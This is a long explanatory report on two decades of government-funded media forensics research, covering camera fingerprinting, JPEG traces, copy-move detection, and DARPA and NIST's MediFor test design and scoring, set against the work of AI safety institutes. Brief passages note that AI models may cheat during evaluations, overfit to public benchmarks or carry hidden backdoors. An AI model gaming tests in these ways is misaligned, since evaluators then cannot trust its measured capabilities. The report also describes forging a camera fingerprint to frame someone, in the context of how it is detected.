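# Two decades of state-funded media forensics and their lessons for AI safety institutes

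## What media forensics programs and AI safety institutes do

Media forensics is the analysis of media files to determine whether they are authentic, how they were altered and where they came from. US and European governments have funded research in it since the early 2000s, at first mostly on photographs and later also on video, audio and text. AI safety institutes are public bodies that test the most capable AI models and study their risks. The first institutes date from November 2023. The British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, but testing remains central to their work.

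Governments fund both media forensics programs and AI safety institutes to independently measure a technology that private developers change faster than public programs run. In its summary of the MediFor program, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, described digital imagery as a playing field that "currently favors the manipulator". Editing software was already widespread, and the forensic tools of the time covered only parts of the problem. AI safety institutes have even less time. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had about the same cyber capabilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two models were GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A four-year research program, roughly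 the length of MediFor, would span at least six intervals of four to seven months.

### From a file to a score

A detector scores how likely an item is to be manipulated or synthetic. It analyzes pixel values or sound samples, including any traces that a camera, compression format or editing program left in them. Scores here run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious items. A score is not necessarily a probability. Unless someone has checked the scores against known cases, a 0.8 means only that the image ranks as more suspicious than one with a 0.7. Some detectors also mark the altered part of an image or video, which researchers call localization.

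Suppose that an evaluator runs a detector on ten images, five manipulated and five authentic, and gets these scores:

| Image | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | manipulated | 0.95 |
| B | manipulated | 0.88 |
| C | authentic | 0.81 |
| D | manipulated | 0.74 |
| E | authentic | 0.62 |
| F | manipulated | 0.55 |
| G | authentic | 0.40 |
| H | authentic | 0.31 |
| I | manipulated | 0.22 |
| J | authentic | 0.10 |

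Someone has to pick a threshold to turn scores into decisions. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags images A to F. These include four of the five manipulated images, so the detection rate is 80%. They also include two of the five authentic images, C and E, so the false alarm rate (the share of authentic images wrongly flagged) is 40%. At a threshold of 0.85, the detector flags only A and B, which eliminates both false alarms but lowers the detection rate to 40%.

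Evaluators often want one figure that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually use the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random authentic item, and this chance is easier to compute by hand. Five manipulated and five authentic images make 25 pairs. A and B each outscore all five authentic images, D outscores four, F three and I one. That puts 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 18 pairs in the right order, so the AUC is 18/25, or 0.72. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

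The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but risky for anyone who has to use one. If every score in the table were halved, the AUC would still be 0.72, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. The AUC also doesn't account for how rare fakes are, so a detector can do very well in a balanced test and still produce mostly false alarms in use. Suppose a newsroom screens 100,000 images, 100 of them fake. Even a detector far better than the one above, with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, would flag 80 fakes and 999 authentic images, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

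### Training data, test data and generalization

Developers build most modern detectors with machine learning. They collect training data, which are items labeled authentic or fake, and an algorithm adjusts the detector's internal parameters until its scores fit the labels. A detector with enough parameters can fit the labels by using accidental features of the training data. For example, if every fake passed through one editing program and every authentic image came directly from a camera, the detector may do little more than recognize how that program saves files. Evaluators therefore measure performance on test data, a separate set of items not used in training.

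Keeping test items separate from training items is necessary, but it isn't enough to show that a detector generalizes. A generator is software, usually an AI model, that produces synthetic media. If the same generator supplied the fakes in both the training data and the test data, a high score shows only that the detector can recognize that generator. Generalization is performance on generators or manipulations absent from the training data. Users usually need this because forgers pick their own tools and new generators keep appearing. A detector can have an AUC near 1 on familiar fakes and near 0.5 on unfamiliar ones.

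Even files from a familiar generator can be hard to identify, because they change before they reach the examiner. Processing that weakens forensic traces, whether ordinary or deliberate, is called laundering. Examples include recompression by a social media platform and refilming a screen with a phone. DARPA acknowledged in *SemaFor*, its summary of the program that followed MediFor, that detection techniques based on statistical fingerprints "can often be fooled with limited additional resources".

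Test data also become less useful once they are public, because developers can train on them or tune their systems until they score well. The score then measures preparation for the test. Evaluators of AI models have the same problem. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell of Scale AI argued that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale had just built a 600-question chemistry test with the US institute and withheld the data. Scale makes its money from evaluation, so Fenkell has an interest in the conclusion, but any detector developer would recognize the problem he describes.

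A sealed test is stricter. The evaluator keeps the data and runs the submitted system on them, so developers never see the items, although they can still learn something from repeated scores.

### The programs, in order

Public funding for media forensics was small at first. In the early 2000s the National Science Foundation and some US defense and justice agencies gave grants to a handful of university groups. In 2011 the European Commission began funding REWIND, a three-year consortium that tried to reconstruct a file's processing history from the traces inside it.

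DARPA's MediFor (Media Forensics) followed in 2016 on a much larger scale and aimed to combine separate techniques into one automated platform for images and video. SemaFor (Semantic Forensics) started in 2020 and looked for errors of meaning as well as statistical traces. It also worked on attribution, which is inferring who or what produced an item, and characterization, which is judging whether someone made or altered it for a malicious purpose. By August 2024, the teams it funded were demonstrating detectors at the hacker convention DEF CON. Meanwhile, European funding had moved toward journalists. InVID (started in 2016), WeVerify (2018) and vera.ai (2022) all developed verification tools for newsrooms.

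### The institutes

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. The institute cannot compel companies to share their models, so it can lose access to them. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. By 12 October, it was evaluating the latest generation of models, according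 to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

The American institute has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, which had also run the evaluations for MediFor. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that agencies followed the order unevenly. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its earlier work carries the earlier names.

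Under the mandate described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses models from rival countries, including for hidden backdoors. In addition, it represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual task for a measurement body. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release.

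In late 2026 the center is in a weak position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It has no permanent director, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform. It still publishes guidance on how to test models, though outsiders can no longer see what its own tests find. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", the help that a model gives users beyond what they could manage without it.

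Control over the center is also shifting. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report in The Information, described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. According to the Associated Press story, officials are informally reporting to a White House office. A bill to establish the center in law cleared a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

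The EU AI Office is both a regulator and an evaluator. The European Commission established it through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect that February. Its main task is to help implement and enforce the EU's AI Act. The enforcement powers over general-purpose models came into force on 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, they allow the Commission to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

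The evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November, the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

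These bodies also belong to an international network. Its founding mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from Canada's industry department (ISED) and dated 21 November 2024, names ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The launch was directly linked to media forensics, because NIST announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. NIST also announced the results of a first joint testing exercise.

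The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The network still had its ten members in July 2026, when it completed its first guidance on best practice, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

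### What the older record can inform

The institutes are about three years old at most, while some of the forensic programs have finished, and their detectors have since been applied to the output of generators that did not exist when the work began. The programs' record is therefore useful to the institutes, within limits. DARPA paid its research teams and could make testing a condition of funding, whereas the British and American institutes test products of companies that can refuse. The institutes also test AI models, which act during the test and may find ways to cheat, whereas an image file stays the same whoever examines it, even if forgers adapt between tests. NIST lists an article on cheating in agent evaluations on CAISI's research blog.

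With those differences in mind, the programs offer evidence on several questions that the institutes face now:

- How well does a score on an evaluator's test predict performance on technology that appears later, and how soon does the test need replacing?
- Who should make the test material, who should hold it, and how much should developers learn about it?
- When funding depends on a score, do researchers neglect abilities that the score leaves out?
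- Which tools, datasets and skilled staff outlast the end of a program, and who goes on paying for them?
- Do the people who have to make decisions, such as editors, investigators and officials, use the results?

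## Early public grants and the first forensic methods

Media forensics was still a small field in the early 2000s. According to *Digital image forensics* (Redi, Taktak and Dugelay, 2010), the IEEE, a large engineering society, published its first papers on the subject in 2003, and growth sped up in about 2005.

Much of the founding work came from Binghamton University in New York State. From January 2006 to November 2008, the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported Jessica Fridrich, a professor of electrical engineering there, along with two postdoctoral researchers, a doctoral student and a laboratory manager. *Advanced Steganographic and Digital Forensic Methods* (Fridrich, 2009) lists delivering working code to the Air Force and the FBI among the project's objectives. The FBI separately funded FIND Camera, a program to make the results available to investigators. The company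 PAR was developing a product for both agencies.

The European Commission funded consortia such as REWIND (2011 to 2014), which CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists under FET Open, a scheme for future and emerging technologies. Politecnico di Milano coordinated the work, and Fraunhofer IDMT's *REWIND* names the other partners, including Imperial College in London, the University of Vigo in Spain and Unicamp in Brazil. CORDIS's *Video device fingerprinting* describes a smaller project, DIVEFOR, in which four members worked from mid-2010 to mid-2014 on identifying video recorders and on data hidden in video, such as watermarks.

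### Matching a photograph to a camera

The Binghamton team's main achievement was a method for matching a photograph to the individual camera that took it. In 1999 a researcher named Kurosawa had shown that stuck and unusually bright pixels could identify a video camera, but some cameras have no such pixels, or correct them. The Binghamton method uses a fainter pattern that every sensor has. Pixels differ slightly in size, and the silicon is not perfectly uniform, so under even light some pixels consistently register a little more than their neighbors. Fridrich, in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*, models the recorded brightness Y of each pixel as

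$$Y = I + IK + \text{noise}$$

where I is the true brightness and K is the pixel's relative error. A pixel with K = 0.01 registers 202 when it should register 200. The values of K for all pixels together form the camera's fingerprint. It is very weak: on an evenly lit, mid-gray image from one Canon camera, it typically shifted a pixel by about 0.7 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

To isolate the fingerprint, the analyst runs a denoising filter on an image and subtracts the cleaned version from the original. The difference, called the residual W, contains the fingerprint, random noise and some remnants of the scene, especially around edges and in textured areas. One residual is too noisy to use as a fingerprint, so the analyst combines several images from the same camera:

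$$\hat{K} = \frac{\sum_k I_k W_k}{\sum_k I_k^2}$$

The formula applies to each pixel separately. Suppose a pixel's true K is 0.01 and there are two images. In the first, the brightness is 200 and the residual is 3, of which 2 comes from the fingerprint and 1 from noise. In the second, the brightness is 50 and the residual is −1, with 0.5 from the fingerprint and −1.5 from noise. The estimate is (200 × 3 − 50 × 1) / (200² + 50²), or about 0.013. A plain average of the ratios 3/200 and −1/50 would give −0.0025, which has the wrong sign. The formula does better because it gives more weight to bright images, where the fingerprint is stronger.

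Fridrich found that a good estimate takes 20 to 50 ordinary photographs, or about half as many out-of-focus pictures of a bright, cloudy sky. The estimate also picks up patterns that cameras of the same model share, such as those from color interpolation, which can make two of these cameras look like one. Subtracting the average of each row and column removes most of these patterns.

The analyst can now test a questioned image by correlating its residual with the pattern the fingerprint would produce at that image's brightness. The correlation may be tiny even for the right camera, but with millions of pixels it can still stand out from chance. In a four-megapixel image, chance correlations are typically around 1/√4,000,000, or 0.0005, so a correlation of 0.01 is 20 times the chance level. If someone may have cropped or shrunk the image, the algorithm tries many positions and scales and keeps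 the best match. Fridrich recommended scoring the match by peak-to-correlation energy (PCE), the square of the highest correlation divided by the average squared correlation at other positions. For the correlation of 0.01 above, PCE is 20², or 400.

The last step is the threshold. Here a false alarm is a match to a camera that did not take the image. If chance correlations follow a normal distribution, the false alarm rate at a PCE threshold τ is at most

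$$P = 1 - \left(1 - Q(\sqrt{\tau})\right)^k$$

where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and k is the number of alignments tried. The analyst picks an acceptable rate and solves for τ. Trying more alignments creates more opportunities for a chance match, so the threshold has to rise. For a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it rose from 45.1 when the algorithm allowed for shrinking to 90% of the original size to 55.9 when it allowed for 30%.

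### From nine cameras to a million images

*Research links digital images, cameras* (Barker, 2006) reported that Fridrich's laboratory had correctly matched all 2,700 pictures to one of nine cameras. But Redi and colleagues noticed a possible weakness in the group's early published tests, which used the same images to estimate the camera fingerprints and to test them. An image correlates better with a fingerprint that contains some of its own noise.

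The Air Force project included a stricter experiment. The team estimated the fingerprint of a Canon G2 from 30 pictures of blue sky, then tested it on 720 other photographs that the camera had taken over four years. They cropped each photograph at random, shrank it to as little as half its size and compressed it. With the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the algorithm missed only two of the 720. It also matched none of 915 images from more than 100 other cameras, but that result cannot confirm the intended false alarm rate, because a rate of 0.3%, some 300 times as high, could still produce no errors in 915 images. Fridrich acknowledged that checking the rate would take millions of images and called this "not feasible".

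Goljan, Fridrich and Filler soon ran a test of nearly that size using images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (2009) reports results for 1,024,050 images from 6,896 cameras. At a PCE threshold of 60, the method missed 2.4% of true matches and had a false alarm rate of about 1 in 42,000. The formula above predicts a false alarm rate of about 2 in 100 million at that threshold, even with four million alignments. Patterns shared between cameras probably explain part of the gap, and mislabeled Flickr images may explain some too.

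A false-match rate of 1 in 42,000 is good enough when the police already suspect a particular camera, but a search of 100,000 fingerprints would produce two or three false matches on average. The threshold of 60 nevertheless became common in the field, according to *Sensor Fingerprints* (Kirchner, 2022). A separate group, Khanna, Mikkilineni and Delp, also checked the method in *Forensic Camera Classification* (2009) and found an accuracy close to 100%.

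By then, Fridrich and Goljan had served as experts for a Scottish law enforcement agency in a court case about child sexual abuse images, where the issue was whether one image came from the same camera as others. Fridrich described it as the first use of the technique in court.

### Traces of editing

The fingerprint can also show where someone altered an image. A region pasted in from elsewhere lacks the right pattern, even if it comes from another part of the same picture, because each pixel's error is specific to its position on the sensor. The algorithm slides a window over the image, often 128 pixels wide, and looks for places where the correlation drops. Dark, overexposed and heavily textured areas also have low correlations, so the analyst first has to predict the correlation an unaltered area of that kind would have. The method misses edits that leave the pattern in place, such as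 Fridrich's example of recoloring a stain to look like blood.

All of this requires the camera, or other images from it. Analysts who have only the questioned file can look for traces of compression. JPEG, the usual photo format, divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block into frequency coefficients, divides these by fixed step sizes and rounds them. If a camera saves a coefficient with a step of 5, only multiples of 5 remain. If an editing program then saves the image again with a step of 3, the values 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 become 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10, and the values 1, 4, 6 and 9 never occur. The pattern is less exact in real images, but a histogram of their coefficients often shows a similar series of dips.

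Dips throughout an image show only that someone saved it twice, which is ordinary. A difference between regions suggests a forgery. If a forger pastes an object into a JPEG photograph and saves the result, the background has been compressed twice on the same 8 × 8 grid. The object has usually been compressed only once, or was first compressed on a grid that no longer lines up. REWIND's *Release of publicly available datasets and software tools* (2013) describes three programs that use such differences to map the probability of forgery across an image. It warns that the programs do not give a yes-or-no answer about authenticity.

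Forgers often hide an object by covering it with a patch from the same image. Copy-move detection looks for the two nearly identical regions this leaves. Comparing every small block with every other would take about 500 billion comparisons in a one-megapixel image. An early method that Redi and colleagues describe avoids this by representing each block as a list of frequency coefficients and sorting the lists, which puts matching blocks next to each other. It then counts how many matching pairs are separated by the same distance and direction. A few such pairs can be coincidence, but hundreds point to a copied patch.

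Alin Popescu and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College replaced the coefficients with a more compact description of each block, which made the search faster and more robust to noise and compression. Forgers could still avoid detection by rotating or resizing the patch before pasting it. Later detectors matched distinctive points that stay recognizable after such changes, though at first they could not outline the copied area exactly.

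### Forging and erasing the traces

By 2010 researchers were also publishing ways to defeat these methods, known as counter-forensics. The most troubling attack forged a camera's fingerprint, which could frame an innocent person. In Fridrich's version, an attacker, Eve, downloads photographs that Alice has posted online and estimates the fingerprint of Alice's camera with the usual formula. She then multiplies an incriminating image from another camera by 1 + αK̂, where K̂ is the estimated fingerprint and α sets its strength. Fridrich conceded that correlation detectors cannot distinguish the copy from a genuine fingerprint.

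Eve's file may also have the wrong compression settings for Alice's camera, or traces of a different color interpolation method, although a skilled forger can fake the right ones. Fridrich's triangle test works even if Eve makes none of these mistakes. Each photograph she uses to estimate the fingerprint also contributes its own random noise, and a little of that noise ends up in the forgery.

Alice takes new pictures and estimates her camera's fingerprint from them. She then measures how strongly this fingerprint correlates with the forgery and with each photograph she has posted. From these figures she can predict how strongly a posted photograph should correlate with the forgery if the two share only the fingerprint. A clearly higher correlation indicates that Eve used that photograph. To learn how much the correlations vary by chance, Fridrich's team used 358 images that were not used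 in the forgeries.

The excess that reveals a forgery is inversely proportional to the number of photographs Eve averages, so the test is weaker for a victim who posts many photographs, although Alice can pool the evidence from all her pictures. She also needs the originals, and someone must first suspect a forgery.

Other attacks remove the fingerprint instead of copying it. DIVEFOR worked on detecting both removal and substitution. Kirchner pointed out that people may have good reasons to remove a fingerprint, since camera identification can also expose journalists' sources and whistle-blowers.

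A cruder attack is to photograph the finished forgery from a screen or a print. The new file has a real camera's fingerprint and may have gone through only one compression, so it contains few of the traces that the methods above detect. REWIND's partners built detectors for these recaptured files. One analyzes the appearance of sharp edges after a second capture. Another, for video, detects the shake of a handheld camera, which moves the whole picture almost uniformly when the camera films a flat screen.

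Ordinary processing did at least as much damage as these attacks. In the Binghamton tests, identification began to fail when the team shrank images to 40% of their original width and height and compressed them at a JPEG quality of 75 or lower. Smartphones then created a more basic problem, because the method works only if each image pixel lines up with the same sensor pixel every time. Many phones shift the picture to steady video or merge several exposures into one photograph. Kirchner lists both as causes of failed identification unless the analyst can undo the shifts. The Flickr error rates therefore apply to the cameras of the 2000s and may not hold for the phones that replaced them.

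### What the grants left behind

The sensor-noise method is the clearest legacy. Kirchner still presented Fridrich's formula as the standard procedure in 2022, and Binghamton University's *Camera Fingerprint* page offers code in Matlab and Python on request. The work also trained specialists. Jan Lukas, a co-inventor of the method, wrote his doctoral dissertation on it in 2006, and Tomas Filler, the doctoral student on the Air Force grant, helped run the Flickr test. DIVEFOR produced 34 papers and four patent applications.

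By April 2013, REWIND had released ten software tools and eight datasets, partly so that others could reproduce its results. Most of the datasets were closely tied to a particular tool. For example, the largest contained 9,600 images for testing detectors that rely on JPEG traces. Half were forgeries, which a program had made in four ways from the same 800 photographs as the authentic images. Only one dataset contained forgeries made by hand, and it had 71 of them.

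More general test sets came from elsewhere. In 2004 Columbia University released 933 authentic and 912 spliced image blocks, each only 128 pixels wide. The Dresden Image Database followed in 2010 with nearly 17,000 images from 73 cameras. Its makers photographed the same scenes with every camera so that an algorithm could not score well by recognizing the scene instead of the camera. *The Forchheim Image Database* (2020) calls the Dresden set one of the field's most important benchmarks, but notes that it has no smartphone pictures and no copies shared on social networks.

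For most of this period, researchers chose their own test images. One group identified cameras with over 95% accuracy on 140 pictures from two models. Another used 200 images from each of nine phones, and its accuracy dropped as the number of phones increased. These results are little help in judging which method was better, and in 2010 Redi and colleagues warned that camera identification methods could not be compared directly.

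REWIND assigned the evaluation of detectors to one partner, and Fraunhofer IDMT developed a framework for testing them automatically. But the evaluator belonged to the consortium whose tools it was testing. Under MediFor, DARPA assigned the evaluation to NIST, which had no detectors of its own in the program.

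## MediFor: how the tests were built and scored

DARPA invited proposals for MediFor in September 2015. Few commercial tools could detect manipulated images, so analysts relied on their background and experience. Route Fifty's *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images* (2015) reports that the agency called this "more art than science". DARPA's call for proposals, *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), asked for technologies to assess visual media automatically. DARPA wanted the finished platform to detect edits, explain how they were made and judge the integrity of the whole file. GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media* describes the output as a numerical measure of integrity, which would let analysts filter and prioritize media in bulk. Matt Turek, a DARPA program manager, compared such tools to spam filters.

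DARPA's summary of the program doesn't include a total budget, but one award gives a rough idea of the scale. Lab Manager's *Does My Eye Deceive Me?* reports $10 million for Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, and fellow researchers.

### Who built what

Fiscus, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview*, describe a program with four separate jobs:

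- Some teams built integrity indicators, which are detectors for particular signs of manipulation, such as inconsistent lighting on a face.
- Other teams wrote software that combined many indicators into one judgment about a file.
- Data producers, including the company PAR Government and the University of Colorado Denver, made the test images and videos.
- NIST designed the tests and scored the results.

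Performers, the teams DARPA paid to build systems, could be large partnerships. Purdue University's *Media Forensics Integrity Analytics* describes one that drew on seven universities.

Performers could advise the data producers but could not supply test images. *User Guide for NIST Media Forensic Challenge (MFC) Datasets* (Guan, Delgado and colleagues, 2021) explains that developers who make their own tests may oversimplify them, concentrate on one kind of edit, or fit their detectors to items they already know. REWIND had little protection against these problems. For MediFor, experienced artists and image editors made the forgeries with ordinary software such as Photoshop and GIMP.

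### One image, from the camera to a score

One of the 2017 test images started as a photograph of a beach with an umbrella. An editor pasted in a bigger copy of the umbrella and then a polar bear from another picture.

While working, the editor used the Journaling Tool, a program developed by PAR Government. It keeps the original photograph, the source of the polar bear, every intermediate version and the final forgery. It also logs the operation that led from each version to the next, with the software and settings. Editors often hid signs of their editing too, for example by saving the finished image with a particular camera's compression settings and altering its metadata.

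The log also produces the answer to the test. After each operation, the tool compares the new image with the previous one and marks the pixels that changed. If the editor later resizes, rotates or crops the picture, the tool transforms the marked area in the same way, so it still lines up with the final image. For the beach photograph, this gives an answer mask with two regions, the umbrella and the bear. Edits to the whole picture, such as an overall blur, don't appear in the mask because they have no region to mark. In 2017 the mask had only one layer, so the bear hid part of the umbrella region. From 2018 each operation had its own layer.

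Robertson, Guan and colleagues show in *Manipulation Data Collection and Annotation Tool for Media Forensics* why comparing the original with the finished forgery afterward doesn't produce a reliable mask. An editor cut a polygon containing a yellow ball out of one photograph and pasted it into another, taken under very similar conditions. A later comparison of the two versions marked only half the ball. The mask recorded during editing covered the whole polygon, and existing forensic algorithms found traces that matched it. A correct detector would have lost points if scored against the mask made afterward. But in an early trial, describing an edit by hand took nearly as long as making it, so their tool automates much of the work.

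A detector taking the localization test returns its own mask. NIST compares the two masks pixel by pixel and computes the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

TP is the number of altered pixels that the detector marked, and FN the number it missed. FP is the number of unaltered pixels that it marked, and TN the number it left unmarked. A perfect mask scores 1, and a mask unrelated to the correct one scores 0. In an image of 100 pixels, 10 of them altered, a detector that marks 10 pixels and gets 5 right has an MCC of (5 × 85 − 5 × 5) / 900, or 0.44. A detector that marks nothing in the same image classifies 90% of the pixels correctly, but NIST gives it a 0.

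One detector scored 0.541 on the beach photograph. When NIST scored the same output against each edit separately, the detector got 0.713 for the copied umbrella and 0 for the polar bear. It had found the umbrella and missed the bear, but no one could tell this from the overall score.

Localization scores also somewhat overstate how well detectors would work in practice. Detectors usually return a grayscale mask, and someone has to decide how dark a pixel must be to count as marked. For each image, NIST tried every threshold and kept the one that scored best against the answer mask. An analyst examining a questioned photograph cannot do this because they have no answer mask.

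Detection is a separate test, for which NIST reports the AUC and the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5%.

### Why NIST could not test every combination

NIST wanted to know which edits defeat which detectors. The obvious way to find out is to test each edit in turn. Fiscus and colleagues started with 70 editing operations, two levels of each, and 125 examples of every case:

$$70 \times 2 \times 125 = 17{,}500 \text{ images}$$

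That is about the size of the tests that NIST actually ran. But forgers seldom stop at one edit, and in the 2019 data the average chain was about four operations long. Any of the 70 operations can fill each of the four places, which gives 70⁴, or about 24 million, possible chains:

$$70^4 \times 2 \times 125 \approx 6 \text{ billion images}$$

The presentation calls this "laughably over execution budget". The figure of 6 billion is a low estimate, since it allows only two levels for a whole chain. If each of the four operations had two levels, the total would be 48 billion. For comparison, Robertson and colleagues count just over 100,000 images in the logs of human editing that the program had collected by then.

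The data producers used automation to supplement human editing. One program added branches to existing logs, for example by saving a forgery at six compression qualities. Another generated whole chains of edits automatically. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2020) report in *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)* that human editing accounted for 30% of the 2018 image test, extended logs for 31% and fully automatic logs for 39%. Some detectors did better on the human forgeries and others on the automatic ones, so the mix could affect a detector's rank. The best detector that year came first on all three types.

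NIST also reused its data through selective scoring. To see how well detectors handled cropping, for instance, it scored them on all the authentic images but only the forgeries that included a crop. This requires no new images, but the forgeries usually contain other edits too, and a detector may be responding to those. The problem was serious in a 2018 test of edits made with generative adversarial networks (GANs), the main type of AI image generator at the time. Many of the images also had conventional edits, such as a change of color balance, and Lee and colleagues advised caution in interpreting the results.

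Selective scoring also produced a suspiciously good result. *Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus and Guan, 2020) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.81 on all manipulations and 0.97 on images that had gone through social media processing. One would expect this processing to lower the score. The likely explanation is that the authentic images came straight from cameras, so a detector could do very well by recognizing the platform's processing, without finding any forgery. On a real social network, authentic photographs go through the same processing, so this shortcut would produce false alarms.

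For 2020, NIST added special studies that varied one factor at a time, and their results fit the same explanation. In the compression study, detectors generally did best on the most heavily compressed forgeries, although compression was supposed to destroy evidence. But deliberate disguise worked as expected. Blurred images became harder to detect when the data producers also applied camera-fingerprint techniques to them, and harder still when they imitated a camera model.

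### Scoring detectors that decline to answer

Many detectors work only on certain images. One that checks the lighting on faces can't assess a photo of an empty beach, and one that looks for JPEG traces needs a JPEG file. If NIST had scored every detector only on the full test, it would have penalized specialized detectors for images they weren't designed to analyze.

NIST therefore scored each detector in two ways. Full scoring counts every image and requires a score even for images the detector would otherwise decline. Opt-in scoring counts only the images the detector did not decline, and NIST reports their share as the trial response rate. If a detector crashes on an image, NIST gives that image a low score and counts it as a response, so developers gain nothing from software that fails on difficult files.

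The response rate is essential because declining a few images can change a score a great deal. Take the earlier example of ten images, where the AUC was 0.72. Suppose the detector declined image C, an authentic image that it scored 0.81, and image I, a manipulated one that it scored 0.22. That leaves four images of each kind, or 16 pairs, of which 15 are in the right order. The AUC rises to 0.94 with a response rate of 80%, although the detector is no better at judging any of the images. It can now identify some images it is likely to misjudge, which is useful to an analyst who has other detectors to turn to.

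Guan and Fiscus (2020), in *Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Overview Talk*, suggested that the method might also suit tests of autonomous systems.

### Take-home and sealed tests

In a take-home test, NIST sent teams the images without the answers. The teams ran their detectors on their own computers and returned the output. In the 2019 round, according to NIST's calendar, the test videos went out on 22 March and submissions were due on 26 April. This gave teams five weeks in which they could look through the files and adjust their detectors to them.

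For a sealed test, teams submitted the detector itself in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. This helped keep the data secret, and the teams that combined indicators also needed working copies of other teams' detectors to train their own systems. Data Machines, a contractor, showed in 2018 that containers would work. NIST used them for image and video manipulation in 2019 and added camera verification and the provenance tasks in 2020.

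NIST divided each year's test data into an open part and two sealed parts. The open part held about a third of the data, and most of the published scores come from it. Lee and colleagues, for example, give only open results for 2018. Even the containers that NIST scored for localization in 2020 ran on the open images.

Open and sealed scores can be compared directly for 2017, when the best detector had an AUC of 0.69 on the open images and 0.70 on the sealed ones. There is no sign that giving teams the open images inflated their scores. After NIST released the open set, newer entries reached 0.82 on it and 0.86 on the sealed images, so the teams had evidently learned more than the answers for particular images. But the sealed images came from the same data producers and, as Guan and colleagues note, resembled the open ones. A sealed test of this kind cannot show how well a detector would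 do on forgeries by people with other habits and tools.

Teams could submit to an automated scoring server, which by April 2020 had received 2,596 submissions and completed 12,142 scoring runs. NIST usually reported the best result. In 2018 one team submitted 27 entries for image detection, and only the highest-scoring entry counted. Picking the best of many attempts on the same images makes a score somewhat optimistic, even if nobody sees the answers.

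### The image results of 2020

The last MediFor image test had 20,000 images. By 9 April 2020, 12 teams had entered 82 detectors. These were the best results:

| Test | Best score | Images answered |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, full scoring | AUC 0.814 | all |
| Detection, opt-in scoring | AUC 0.855 | 63% |
| Localization | MCC 0.247 | 94% |

A team called Mayachitra achieved the AUC of 0.814. A detector from Purdue and Politecnico di Milano, the university that had coordinated REWIND, scored 0.81. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 43.6% of the manipulated images. In the earlier newsroom example, with 100 fakes among 100,000 images, it would flag about 44 fakes and 4,995 authentic images, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. It would have some value as a spam filter, because it would cut the pile to about a twentieth of its size, but it would miss more than half of the fakes.

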